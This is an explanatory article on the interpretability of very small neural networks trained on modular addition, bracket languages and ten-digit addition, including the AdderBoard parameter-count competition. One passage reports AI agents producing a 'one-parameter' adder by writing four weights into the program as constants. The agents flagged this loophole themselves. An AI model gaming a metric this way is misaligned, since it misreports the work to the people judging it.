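### Why the loss sometimes jumps up

Both small and large models can have loss spikes during training, in which the loss suddenly rises and then recovers. Odonnat and colleagues could see what had moved in the plane just before a spike, and they identify two causes.

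The first is normalisation near the origin. Suppose the sum of a token and a position vector is (2, 0), and one training step adds (0, 0.1). The direction changes by about 3°. If the sum is (0.1, 0), the same step changes the direction by 45°, and a step of (−0.2, 0) reverses it. The sensitivity of x/|x| grows in proportion to 1/|x|, but the gradient doesn't indicate a reversal, because it describes only very small steps, and a very small step straight towards the origin leaves the direction unchanged. When an embedding on the circle jumps like this, its attention weight and value also change, and the later layers receive inputs they weren't trained on.

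The researchers suggest multiplying x/|x| by a smooth function of |x| that is 0 when |x| = 0 and 1 when |x| ≥ 1, so that short vectors would stay short. They offer this as an idea to test at larger scale.

The second cause is in the feed-forward network. Its decision boundaries can pass so close to the sequence embeddings that a slight shift puts a whole cluster on the wrong side. The risk is greatest when some output weights are large, or when many small ones point in similar directions and add up, because the output then changes steeply near a boundary. In the invented model above, the two middle clusters are only 0.1 from the boundary between 0 and 1 and contain 20 of the 32 arrangements. If both crossed in the same step, accuracy would fall from 100% to 37.5%. Penalizing large weights might prevent such spikes, as might a wider hidden layer, which could spread the computation over more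 units.

The same two suspected causes appear in a much larger model. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) studies loss spikes that arise from normalisation and weight decay. In a transformer with 187 million parameters, the direction in which the loss curved most sharply lay mainly in the feed-forward networks, and increasingly so as training went on. Turning off weight decay in those networks made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss. So although weight decay keeps weights small, it isn't a reliable fix for the steep boundaries that Odonnat and colleagues saw.

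### How often training succeeds

The starting weights seem to determine which kind of solution a model reaches. The attention patterns at the end of training resembled those at the start. Changing the batch size or the learning rate (the size of each training step) with the same starting weights didn't change the final arrangement much. The researchers drew these conclusions by inspecting plots by eye.

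The same settings had a large effect on whether the model had finished learning after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. With fixed starting weights, slight changes to the batch size, number of hidden units or learning rate sharply raised or lowered test accuracy. Averaging over 100 runs made the curves more regular, but results still varied widely between runs. The researchers attribute this to the unpredictable time the model takes to leave the flat stretch. If they're right, some of the failed runs were only slow, and results at 1,000 epochs don't distinguish them from runs that would never succeed.

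To study success and failure more closely, they trained 20 models and counted a test accuracy above 90% as a success. This threshold is sensible for p = 2. The training set is 2,048 random draws from the 4,096 possible strings, so it contains about 1,600 different ones. If the test strings are also random draws, a model that memorised its training data and guessed the rest would get about 70%.

The successful models had denser activations: fewer of their hidden units had outputs close to zero, whether "close" meant within 0.001 or within 10. Earlier research had found sparse activations in transformers trained on images and text. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that sparse modular addition requires many neurons, but the four-unit solution above shows that it doesn't, at least for p = 2. Training may find solutions that use many neurons more easily. The difference in density may also partly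 reflect the size of the weights, because a model that never left the flat stretch could have small weights and therefore small outputs in every unit. Either way, dense activations make the successful models harder to interpret, because a person would have to follow more hidden units.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 3, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. More models succeeded as the dimension rose, and all of them did from eight dimensions upwards. The researchers say this is because low-dimensional embeddings limit what a model can express. But some two-dimensional models with the same architecture solve the task, so the others can't be failing for lack of suitable weights. The extra dimensions must make suitable weights easier to find. They give training more directions in which to reduce the loss, and they let embeddings move around each other instead of having to pass close to the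 origin or through another token's place on the circle, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

### From modulus 2 to modulus 3

Raising p makes the task much harder to learn from 2,048 examples. There are p⁵ possible five-token beginnings, so each appears about 64 times in the training data for p = 2, eight times for p = 3 and twice for p = 4. For p = 5, there are more beginnings than examples. According to the first version of the paper, models trained from scratch for 1,000 epochs learned nothing for p above 3. According to the revision's appendix, they learned nothing for p above 4.

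The task is easier for a model that already ignores the order of the first five tokens. For p = 5, it has to label 126 combinations, with about 16 examples of each on average. Odonnat and colleagues therefore trained models on p = 2 for 1,000 epochs, added an embedding for the token 2, and trained them for another 1,000 epochs on p = 3. They also tried larger second moduli, up to 10. Across more than 250 runs per setting, the models trained in two stages did better than models trained only on the harder task. They also trained for twice as many epochs, and it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from that.

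However, extra training can't explain which of them succeeded. Only models that had formed exactly six clusters on p = 2 reached 100% accuracy on p = 3, while those that had solved p = 2 with extra clusters or fuzzy groups did not. A six-cluster model's position vectors and query are useful for any modulus, whereas a list of special cases for 0s and 1s has to change when 2s appear.

Even when two models have the same accuracy on p = 2, the number of clusters helps predict which can learn p = 3. This is good evidence that the plots show something real about how the models work. It also suggests that the arrangement easiest to read may be the most reusable, at least for this task.

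The one p = 3 solution shown in detail is less tidy than the ideal. It started from a model with leaky attention and ended close to where it began. The query gives most attention to relevant 0s and 1s and some to 0s and 1s at positions 7 and 10, and the value matrix again compensates for the leak. The 2s must still get a little attention. Otherwise, if positions 7 and 10 also held 2s, only the relevant 0s in strings starting 0 0 2 2 2 and 0 2 2 2 2 would get any attention, and the two strings would have practically the same sequence embedding even though their answers are 0 and 2.

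### Grids and circles without attention

In the model that Muşat studied, every position matters and there is nothing for attention to select. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 16 modulo 17. The model adds their two-dimensional embeddings and passes the sum through a hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and a linear readout. It has no normalisation and no residual connections. Training uses 80% of the 153 possible pairs, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one pair, and the remaining 20% test whether the model generalises. (The much wider model of addition modulo 113 in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* trains on only 30% of the pairs.)

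The 17 embeddings tend to form a grid or a circle. The simplest grid is a row with equal steps, in which number i has the embedding i·u for a fixed vector u. The pairs 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 then both land on 8u. If 3 + 5 was missing from the training data, the model can still label it correctly, because it has learned the label for 8u from other pairs. The sum 12 + 13 lands on 25u, a different point whose correct label is also 8, and the hidden layer has to learn this separately.

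On a circle of radius 1, number i is at an angle of 2πi/17. The sum of the embeddings of i and j is a vector of length

2 cos(π(i − j)/17)

in the direction π(i + j)/17, where a negative length means the opposite direction. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the origin. Both 3 + 5 and 0 + 8 point towards 85°, and 12 + 13 points exactly the other way. The decision regions look like slices of a pizza, and Muşat identifies this arrangement with the "pizza" algorithm that earlier work had found in other networks. Its weak spot is near the centre, where the slices are thin. The sum for 3 + 5 has a length of 1.86 but the one for 0 + 8 has a length of only 0.18, so a slight error puts 0 + 8 in the wrong slice.

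Muşat trained 100 models for 2,000 epochs at each of four levels of weight decay. In the table, a pair is a grid imperfection if the sum closest to its own comes from a pair with a different answer.

| Weight decay | Models with circles | Accuracy on unseen pairs, circles | Accuracy on unseen pairs, others | Imperfections, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 18.2% | 102.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 77.4% | 34.8% | 72.7 |
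| 0.6 | 12 | 65.9% | 51.6% | 39.6 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 60.4% | 46.7% | 31.6 |

Guessing would give about 6%, so even the models without weight decay learned something general. But no setting averaged more than about 53% over all 100 runs. At each level of weight decay, non-circular models with fewer imperfections did better on unseen pairs, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.92. That isn't very surprising, since an imperfection is by definition a pair whose nearest neighbour would give the wrong answer. Raising the weight decay from 0.6 to 1.0 made the grids tidier but lowered the accuracy. Evidently tidy embeddings are not enough if the later layers can't use them, and such strong weight decay may keep the hidden layer's weights too small to draw sharp boundaries.

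To explain where the grids and circles come from, Muşat treats the sums of embeddings as particles that exert forces on each other. Two forces produce clustering:

- Sums with different answers repel each other, with a strength inversely proportional to their distance, because the model has to fit a boundary between them.
- Sums with the same answer attract each other with constant strength.

A third force produces alignment. When two sums lie less than 90° apart as seen from the origin, each pushes the other outwards along its own direction if their answers match, and inwards if they don't. The reasoning is that a hidden unit with a small bias has its line close to the origin, so it is most useful when it points straight at a group of sums that share an answer.

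Weight decay makes both kinds of force stronger. It keeps the weights small, so that boundaries stay wide and can push on sums some distance away. It also keeps the biases small, which gives the sums a common centre to line up around. Without weight decay, the later layers can fit whatever arrangement the embeddings have, and the embeddings stop improving.

Muşat then simulated 17 particles moving under these forces, with no neural network. The particles formed circles, grids and imperfect grids. With all three forces at strength 1, 17 of 100 simulations produced circles, close to the 18 in the models with a weight decay of 1.0. Halving the alignment force produced no circles, and doubling it produced 56.

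The simulation shows that these forces are enough to produce the observed shapes, but not that the gradients in the trained models follow the proposed formulas. One could check this directly by computing both at the same moment in training. Muşat describes the argument for the forces as qualitative and says that their origin needs further work. The study also includes models with three and four dimensions, but shows them only as projections onto pairs of coordinates, which give only a rough idea of whether a grid or circle is there.

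## Ten-digit addition: weights that exist and weights that training finds

The AdderBoard is a public competition to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It ranks models with hand-set weights separately from models with trained weights, which distinguishes what a tiny transformer can represent from what it can learn. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains the competition, started it in 2026 after asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644.

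By April 2026, the smallest hand-coded model on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. The hand-coded model has two-dimensional embeddings, queries and keys, while the trained model has three-dimensional embeddings and a head dimension of 4. Reports outside the leaderboard describe smaller models. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a hand-coded one with 5, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes. Ganesan gives the previous hand-coded record as 10 parameters, or 6 by a disputed count.

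A model qualifies for the board if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. The checking program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries. The model must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input. The code that runs it must be generic enough to work unchanged with weights for a different task. Entrants can specialise the training data as much as they like, but the learning algorithm must be generic. Only unique parameters count, so a matrix that the model uses in two places counts once, and fixed position encodings are not counted.

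### Lining up the digits

The usual design follows the school method of adding one column at a time, starting with the units, and carrying. The layout of Ganesan's model reverses each number, pads it to ten digits and puts a 0 after it as a separator. For 78 + 56 = 134, the 8 and 7 are therefore at positions 0 and 1, the 6 and 5 are at positions 11 and 12, and the answer starts at position 22.

Digits in the same column are always 11 positions apart, so a position encoding that puts position t at the angle 2πt/11 on a circle gives them the same point. Once the model has written the 4 at position 22, the next digits to add are the 7 and the 5, which are one step further round the circle. A head whose query is turned by one step gives these two equal weight and returns their average, 6. The neighbouring points score cos(2π/11), or 84% of the top score. Ganesan's model multiplies the scores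 by 60, which leaves each neighbour with about 1/14,000 of the weight of a correct digit, provided nothing else rescales the scores.

Rotary encodings can do the same job. They rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes the attention score depend on the distance between the two tokens. The four smallest hand-coded models on the April list use a rotary encoding that repeats every 19 positions. The 62-parameter trained model rotates two pairs of coordinates, with θ = 3. By the standard formula, the slower pair repeats every 2π√3 ≈ 10.9 positions, which is almost exactly the distance between matching digits in a layout like Ganesan's.

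### Carrying

Let s be the sum of the two digits in a column plus any carry coming in. For whole numbers, two ReLU units are enough to tell whether the column produces a carry:

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

This is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more. In the tens column of the example, s = 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the carry is 4 − 3 = 1. The digit to write is s − 10 × carry = 3, and the parabolic readout can turn that number into a token.

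Attention puts a little weight on the wrong positions, so s is never exactly a whole number. Suppose s should be 9 but comes out as 9.1. The carry is then 0.1 and the digit is 9.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 8.1, so the model outputs 8 instead of 9. Between 9 and 10, the formula multiplies errors by nine, so s has to be accurate to within 1/18. A steeper version of the carry, 5 × (ReLU(s − 9.4) − ReLU(s − 9.6)), tolerates errors of up to 0.4 but needs larger weights.

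The model also has to know whether a carry is coming in. It could look at the digits of the previous column, but if they add up to 9, the answer depends on the column before that, and so on. The digit that the model has already written settles the matter. If the previous column's two digits add up to r and the model wrote o, then

r − o = 10 × (carry out) − (carry in)

which is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't. In the example, the units give 14 − 4 = 10 and the tens give 12 − 3 = 9, so both columns produce a carry. The gap between 0 and 9 also leaves far more room for error than the gap between 9 and 10 in the ReLU formula.

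Ganesan's model works this way. One head fetches the current pair of digits, and a second combines the previous pair with the last written digit into (r − o)/3. A sigmoid, a smooth step function, converts this into a carry of 0 or 1. Digit k then gets the score

cos(2π(7 + 5 + 1 − k)/10)

for the tens column, which is highest at k = 3. The cosine repeats every ten units, so the model never has to subtract 10. Its five parameters are the embedding scale 2π/10, the sharpness of attention, the sharpness and threshold of the carry step, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits into their sum.

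A model that did not use its own output would have to read columns further back. The table shows how often it would fail on random ten-digit sums if it set the carry to 0 whenever each column it read added up to 9.

| Earlier columns in view | Random sums with an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.03% |

A model could therefore qualify while using only three earlier columns to compute each digit. Failing all ten edge cases would lower its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Most entries report 100%, which rules out that limitation, but a score of 99% alone would not be evidence that a model had learned to carry in general.

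### Putting the whole sum in one coordinate

A 36-parameter entry by a contributor called alexlitz never works out a carry. It keeps the digits in their normal order and puts the whole sum into one coordinate. As *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains, the design relies on ALiBi, a position method that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. If the score falls by ln 10 per position, the attention weight falls tenfold, so a head that looks back at a fixed marker gives each position its own power of ten. The first layer multiplies the digits by these powers, and the second averages the results over the string. (An average divides by the number of tokens, so the design scales the numbers it will compare with the total in the same way.)

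The model subtracts the digits it has already written from the sum, which leaves the part still to be written. For 78 + 56, it starts with 134, or 1.34 hundreds, and picks the digit k for which k + 0.5 is closest to 1.34, which is 1. That leaves 34, or 3.4 tens, so it picks 3. The remaining 4 is equally far from 3.5 and 4.5, so the last place needs a small upward adjustment to make the model pick 4.

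The computer's own arithmetic does the carrying when it adds ordinary numbers, so the number format must hold all eleven digits of the answer. Around 10 billion, the standard 32-bit format can store only multiples of 1,024, so the model uses 64 bits. According to the blog post, training probably could not find this solution, because the output scores are huge and hardly anyone trains with 64-bit numbers.

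A shorter version is learnable, at least without attention. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), Ziming Liu replaced attention with a short convolution, which combines each column with its neighbours using the same weights everywhere. Before training, he worked out by hand a solution that gives the current column weight 1, the previous one 0.1 and the one before that 0.01. If these columns add up to 12, 9 and 12 respectively, the weighted total is 12 + 0.9 + 0.12 = 13.02, and rounding down to 13 gives the correct digit, 3. If they add up to 12, 9 and 9, with a carry coming into the last, the total is only 12.99, so the digit comes out as 2 instead of 3.

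Liu expected such weights to be hard to learn, but his trained model came close to them. It has two blocks, each with a convolution and a feed-forward network. In the first block, the weights for the three columns are roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, and the two digits in each column have similar weights.

He estimates that the hand-built version would be 99.5% accurate, enough to qualify. That is about right for per-digit accuracy, but the board requires the whole answer to be correct. By the table above, a model that sees only two earlier columns gets about 96.4% of sums right. The trained model's second block can let it see four earlier columns, which would be enough to qualify.

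### How the supposed minimums fell

Claude Code's first model had 16-dimensional embeddings, and its search seemed to show a sharp transition at that width. Several people then reported that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, and independent teams settled on seven dimensions as the best width. The table lists some of the trained models from there down, all but the last of which are on the April list.

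| Parameters | Embedding dimension | What made it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 16 | Starting point, two layers |
| 777 | 7 | One layer, shared input and output embeddings, curriculum |
| 311 | 4 | Low-rank matrices |
| 234 | 6 | Separate coordinates for digits and positions, positions on a spiral |
| 122 | 3 | Rotary positions |
| 62 | 3 | Digits on an arc, more shared matrices |
| 57 | 5 | One matrix in three roles |

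Low-rank factors replace a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 7 × 14 matrix has 98 numbers, while a 7 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 14 matrix together have 63. Weight tying uses one matrix for several purposes. The 62-parameter model uses the same matrix for keys and values, and the transpose of its query matrix produces the attention output. This model and MicroAdder both space the ten digits evenly along a circular arc, so a radius, a starting angle and a step size replace a table of coordinates.

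These changes reduce the number of parameters but not necessarily the number of dimensions. MicroAdder has the fewest parameters of any trained model in the table, but its vectors have five coordinates. Two are for the digit and can be plotted directly, and the other three are for the position.

Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter model and reduced it to 57 parameters in twelve steps. He found most of these steps by looking at trained weights. One earlier version placed its digits on an ellipse whose two learned radii differed by only 0.5%, so he made them equal. Another had five query and key coordinates, but the weights for the fifth were all close to zero, so he removed that coordinate.

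Constraints that failed at one size often worked at a smaller one. With six-dimensional embeddings, sharing one set of normalisation weights across the model reduced accuracy to 61.5%, and a rank-1 attention output reduced it to 0.08%. Both constraints worked with five dimensions and a single head. Nor could the constraints that would work always be predicted from a model's weights. In a model with separate value and output matrices, the two were dissimilar, yet a model that used a single matrix for both also learned to add.

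Each of the earlier minimums reflected only the limits of the training recipes then in use. The hand-coded models show that two embedding dimensions are enough to represent addition, but they don't show whether any recipe could train a model that narrow.

### From one seed in ten to three in three

The trained adders tend to learn abruptly. For about the first 20,000 steps, MicroAdder gets 50–70% of digits right but almost no complete sums. Its accuracy on complete sums then jumps from near 0% to over 90% within a few thousand steps, and fluctuates before settling. Researchers call such late, sudden generalisation grokking. Gopalani and Hu found a similar jump in a transformer that added numbers of up to four digits. Before the jump, it had learned only the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1 because it is the final carry.

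Random sums teach long carries poorly because they rarely contain them. A carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine other columns occurs in about one random ten-digit sum in two billion. Zarechnev therefore made 80% of the early training examples rich in carries and reduced that share to zero over the course of training. An earlier version had used 30% and removed the carry examples once digit accuracy passed 90%. With a large share of carry examples, that rule caused a loop in which accuracy rose, the examples disappeared, accuracy fell and the examples came back. Lowering the share on a fixed schedule avoided this.

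About one seed in ten succeeded with the old method and three out of three with the new one, which Zarechnev describes as a rise from about 10% to 100%. The improvement is probably real, since three successes in a row would be a one-in-a-thousand event at the old rate. But the new rate could be well below 100%, because three successes would also happen about 5% of the time if only 37% of seeds worked. The comparison is between a 75-parameter and a 74-parameter model, trained with different shares of carry examples and different schedules. Zarechnev's *MicroAdder* repository, run under the name evindor, lists one successful seed for the 57-parameter model.

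More runs would make such claims firmer. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured grokking as a success rate across many seeds, using an 11,856-parameter transformer on modular arithmetic. Whether the model generalised depended on how much of the task its training set covered, and the coverage needed depended mainly on the modulus. Zarechnev's curriculum may work for a related reason, since it covers the kinds of carry that random sums leave out.

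### What the parameter counts leave out

The record parameter counts depend heavily on which numbers are included. *TinyAdder*, the code for alexlitz's powers-of-ten model, comes in versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters. The 95 are all the non-zero weights, and the 36 leave out weights that only copy a number from one place to another. The 9 are distinct numbers that the program reuses and expands into larger tables, which tests the limits of the rules, according to a comment in the code.

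Ganesan's AI agents took this further. After one designed the 5-parameter model, the next session produced a "one-parameter" version in two and a half minutes by writing four weights into the program as constants. The agents pointed out the loophole themselves, and stricter counting put the total back at five. Even five may be too low, because none of the five listed parameters makes the written digit negative. A plain average of the previous two digits and the written digit would be (r + o)/3, so a fixed sign somewhere in the design must do that.

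Position encodings that aren't counted as parameters raise a similar problem, because they can contain part of the solution. An encoding that repeats every 11 positions already pairs up the digits, so the model only has to use that pairing. MicroAdder's encoding is a circle of radius 3.5 that rises by 0.15 per position. These values are fixed constants, so they don't add to the parameter count, but the earlier 74-parameter model had learned almost the same ones, 3.56 and 0.17. So although the 57-parameter model starts from random weights, its design contains information from an earlier training run.

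Paradigm runs a separate competition with stricter rules, described in *About the Addition Competition*. It counts frozen parameters and most stored constants as well as trainable parameters. This would raise MicroAdder's total from 57 to 67 if the program stored its ten frozen position numbers as tensors. Paradigm also checks that later tokens can't affect earlier predictions and that the code for reading the answer doesn't do the addition. Its 99% threshold is the same as AdderBoard's.

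Even a count of every stored number would leave out what the designer built into the architecture, so a low count partly reflects how well the designer understood addition. Ganesan's cosine readout has base-ten arithmetic built in, and Liu's convolution can use only neighbouring columns. Liu admits that his design may be overfitted to addition, but argues that other problems, such as predicting the motion of planets, have a similar local structure. His model has no attention and takes digits as plain numbers instead of tokens, so AdderBoard's rules would exclude it. He also suggests that a recurrent network, which passes its state from one step to the next, could add with fewer than ten parameters.

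This makes it hard to measure the gap between the smallest model that can represent addition and the smallest that training can find. Zarechnev compares his 57 parameters with hand-coded models of 36 to 40 and concludes that training needs about 1.4 times as many. The ratio is 5.7 against the 10-parameter model on the board and 11.4 against Ganesan's. Zarechnev calls 36–40 parameters the "representational floor", but a hand-coded model gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, which could be much lower, as the later entries showed.

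The ratios also compare different architectures, so a fairer test would take one hand-coded design, start its free parameters at random values and measure how often training finds working ones. For Ganesan's model, training would search over five parameters. If it failed, the cause would be the shape of the loss rather than a lack of parameters. If it succeeded, much of the present gap would come from the architecture entrants choose before training.

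### Were the trained models interpreted or only compressed?

The designer of a hand-coded adder knows how it works because they chose the weights, but someone has to work out how a trained adder works, and their explanation can be wrong even if the model has few parameters. MicroAdder comes with more explanation than most entries, though its repository describes the write-up as a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

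According to *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, a website about the 67-parameter version, attention averages the two digits in a column, the vertical coordinate (height) of the average encodes their sum, and two hidden units detect whether the sum is at least 10. This explanation depends on the angle at which the arc starts. As on Muşat's circles, the direction of the average depends only on the sum of the two digits, but its length also depends on their difference, so the height depends on both. With the 57-parameter model's spacing of 7.7° and an arc that started at 0°, 4 and 4 would have a height of 0.51 on a circle of radius 1, while 0 and 9 would have a height of 0.47, even though their sum is larger. If the arc were centred on the horizontal axis instead, every pair that adds up to 9 would have a height of zero, and the sign of the height would detect carries perfectly.

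The arc may be a compromise between keeping digits distinguishable and allowing them to be averaged. It covers only 69°, so neighbouring digits are 7.7° apart, compared with 36° on a full circle. For vectors of the same length, this makes the correct digit's lead over the nearest wrong digit in the readout about 21 times smaller. Zarechnev calls the spacing near-optimal for telling ten digits apart, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. But on a full circle, distant digits would nearly cancel when averaged, as they do in Muşat's circular models, and the same direction could represent two different sums.

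The account of carrying is less complete. A rule that a column carries only when its two digits add up to at least 10 fails for columns that add up to 9 and receive a carry. By the table above, a model that followed this rule would get about 35% of random sums wrong. The trained model got all 10,010 test sums right, so it must be using other information as well.

Zarechnev's paper gives two accounts of how the model tracks carries. It first argues that a one-layer model can't use its earlier outputs for this and has to look at the input digits instead. Later, it describes the 57-parameter model as passing carries through its own outputs. The first argument is mistaken, because the model writes the units digit first and can attend to every digit it has already written. Changing one of those digits and checking whether the next prediction changes would help decide between the two accounts,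 but neither the paper nor the website reports this experiment.

An explanation of how one version works may not apply to the next. The 67-parameter model's normalisation weights enlarge one of the two digit coordinates 16 times as much as the other. In the 57-parameter model, those two weights are almost equal, and the weight that stands out belongs to a position coordinate. Zarechnev concludes that tying one more matrix led to a qualitatively different solution.

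He also says that detecting carries requires two hidden units, because models with one got only 60% of digits right. Ganesan's model detects them with a single sigmoid. Two units may be necessary with MicroAdder's GELU function, or training may have failed to find a one-unit solution.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* explains how a trained one-layer model adds numbers of up to about five digits, without trying to make the model as small as possible. It finds that the model handles each digit of the answer in a separate stream, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. A single rule for carrying would therefore misdescribe the model, even if the rule gave the right answers.

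Of the small adders, Liu's has the closest match between a prediction and trained weights. He wrote down the ratio before training and then found it in the first block. The match covers only the convolution weights. The rest of the 181 parameters remain unexplained, including those in the feed-forward networks, which would have to turn the weighted total into a digit.

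## Testing an explanation, and small models that resist one

Nobody can test a ten-digit adder on every sum, because there are 10²⁰ of them and testing a million a second would take about three million years. Several of the other trained models have so few possible inputs that a laptop could run every input.

| Task | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 17 | 153 |
| Sparse modular addition, modulus 2 | 4,096 |
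| Sparse modular addition, modulus 3 | 531,441 |
| Recalling the last even number, full window ending in + | 35,831,808 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |

In the recall model, a full window that ends in + has seven other positions, each holding one of twelve tokens, so there are 12⁷ (about 36 million) such windows. Of these, 6⁷ = 279,936 contain no even number, so any answer to them counts as correct. Only about 22 million of the windows can occur in strings generated by the training recipe, because the recipe fixes what follows each +. Weighting each window by how often the recipe produces it would give the model's exact error rate on data from that recipe.

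Mahajne and Moldwin measured the error on held-out samples instead. Their settings list 50 batches of eight windows per evaluation, which would contain about 740 positions. Even if the model got all 740 right, its true error rate could be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. If that rate held across all possible windows, there would be about 140,000 failures. Testing every possible window would find them all, and anyone could then check whether they occur where the account of the attention scores predicts.

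### Changing the model, or building another

Researchers can test an explanation of how a model gets its answers by changing part of the model, retraining it, or building a new one from the explanation. Knowing the model's exact accuracy isn't enough to explain how it gets those answers.

An ablation removes part of the computation, usually by replacing a vector with zero or with its average. An edit replaces the vector with something specific, and a good explanation should predict the result. Suppose someone gives every key the same position height in the hand-set version of the recall model. For the string 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the two 4s together then get 99.5% of the attention, because their token height is slightly greater than the 6's. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will wrongly answer 4, which is a much stricter test than predicting only that the model will fail.

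Ablations can mislead because they give later layers inputs that those layers weren't trained to handle. The result also depends on whether the rest of the model is allowed to adapt. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discusses two studies of ordinary language models whose results seem to conflict. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) switched off one attention head at a time and found that the most important heads usually had no readable attention pattern. Voita and colleagues (2019) penalised the number of heads while letting the others adjust, and most of the heads that survived had an identifiable role. A model with a single head avoids this ambiguity because it has no other heads to adjust.

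Training from new seeds tests whether an explanation holds for the task or only for one run. Building a model by hand tests whether the described algorithm is sufficient, but not whether the trained model uses it. A hand-built model can even outperform the trained one while working differently.

### Attention patterns that mislead

Wen and colleagues studied Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets. For example, [ ] is balanced but [ ( ] ) is not. The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The obvious interpretable solution is an attention head that attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

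But a head can also solve the task by attending to everything equally. Suppose [ at depth 1 has the value u, ( at depth 2 has the value v, and the matching ) has the value −v. After [(), v and −v cancel, leaving only u, the value of the unmatched [. If every combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, the deepest direction that remains identifies the bracket to close. Wen and colleagues study two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such transformer that predicts perfectly at every length must make matched pairs cancel in this way. Matched pairs can cancel under uniform attention, but also under many other attention patterns. In a separate theorem, they show that two transformers that compute different functions can share any one weight matrix.

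Their trained models had two layers, one head and 50 coordinates, which is too many to plot directly. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. The researchers trained each architecture from 40 random starts and measured the squared distance between the resulting attention tables. The average was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random tables. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. They suggest that the constraint leaves fewer solutions for training to reach. A two-dimensional embedding is also a severe constraint, but whether it similarly reduces the variation between seeds is an open question.

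Even a tidy attention pattern can be irrelevant to how a model does its task. A one-layer transformer learned to copy strings of brackets with over 90% accuracy, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. The task can't be inferred from this pattern, because the residual connection carries each token to the output and the model can copy without using attention.

A measure that covered the whole attention step was more informative. Models in which matched brackets cancelled more completely did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the length of those in training. Adding a penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on these strings.

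Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component at a time, and they state that their criticism doesn't contradict circuit-level work on a particular model. Someone could defend the recall model's explanation in the same way, since that explanation doesn't rely on the attention weights alone.

### Memorising a table with no pattern

Following every component of a model may not be enough to explain it. During an internship at Paris Dauphine University, a researcher trained a one-layer transformer with three-dimensional embeddings, three attention heads and no feed-forward network. It had to map each of the 25 possible pairs of tokens from a five-token vocabulary to an arbitrarily assigned third token. The model has about 90 parameters, counting each head's query and key matrices as one combined matrix and its value and output matrices as another. Although that is far fewer than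 the recall model has, the researcher found no clear algorithm in the smaller model.

The model is unusually easy to visualise. Layer normalisation maps three-dimensional token embeddings onto a circle, so each token becomes an angle, whereas it would reduce two-dimensional embeddings to two points. A pair of tokens is then a pair of angles, or a point on a torus, which can be drawn as a flat square whose opposite sides join. The 25 pairs form a grid on this square. The researcher coloured every point on the square by the token the model would predict there, and the boundaries between colours were intricate.

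Most of the intricacy comes from attention. The second token divides its attention between itself and the first token, so only the difference between their two scores matters. If that difference is s, the first token gets a weight of 1/(1 + eˢ). With queries and keys of one coordinate, and with the two angles θ₁ and θ₂ measured from suitable starting points,

s = (a + A cos(θ₂ + φ)) × (b + B cos(θ₂ − φ) − B cos θ₁)

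where a, A, b, B and φ depend on the weights. The first factor is the query, and the second is the difference between the two keys. Multiplied out, this is a trigonometric polynomial: a constant plus cosines of θ₁, θ₂ − φ, θ₂ + φ, 2θ₂, θ₁ + θ₂ + φ and θ₂ − θ₁ + φ, each with its own coefficient. (In the expansion the researcher published, the last two cosines have opposite signs, but multiplying out gives them the same sign.)

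The factored form is still readable. As in any head with one coordinate, the query's sign determines which key gets the higher score, so the boundary between attending to the first token and the second lies where the query is zero or the keys are equal.

The trained heads had three coordinates each, so s was the sum of three such products. This polynomial has eleven terms but only nine free parameters, because two coefficients follow from the others. The sum generally doesn't factor, so its boundary can't be read as two simple conditions. The three heads also add their outputs before the readout divides the space into regions. The researcher could trace each edge in the combined attention output to a particular head, but neither the edges nor the positions of the outputs obviously corresponded to the final predictions.

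One hypothesis was that each head memorises a separate subset of the pairs. However, no head predicted such a subset correctly when the other heads were removed. Removing them may have caused this result, so the researcher tried two further experiments.

The first varied the contribution of each head and plotted accuracy on a triangle whose corners represented the three heads. Accuracy over all the pairs was highest in the middle, where the heads contributed equally, as they did in training. For pairs with a particular answer, the result varied with the seed. Sometimes one head seemed responsible, sometimes two together, and sometimes there was no pattern.

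In the second experiment, the researcher trained one head, froze it, trained the next, and so on. If separate memorisation worked as well as joint memorisation, this model should have been as accurate as one whose heads were trained together, but it was less accurate. The researcher concluded that dividing the pairs among the heads isn't the best use of a model this small. However, the later heads had less training time than the first, which may explain some of the gap.

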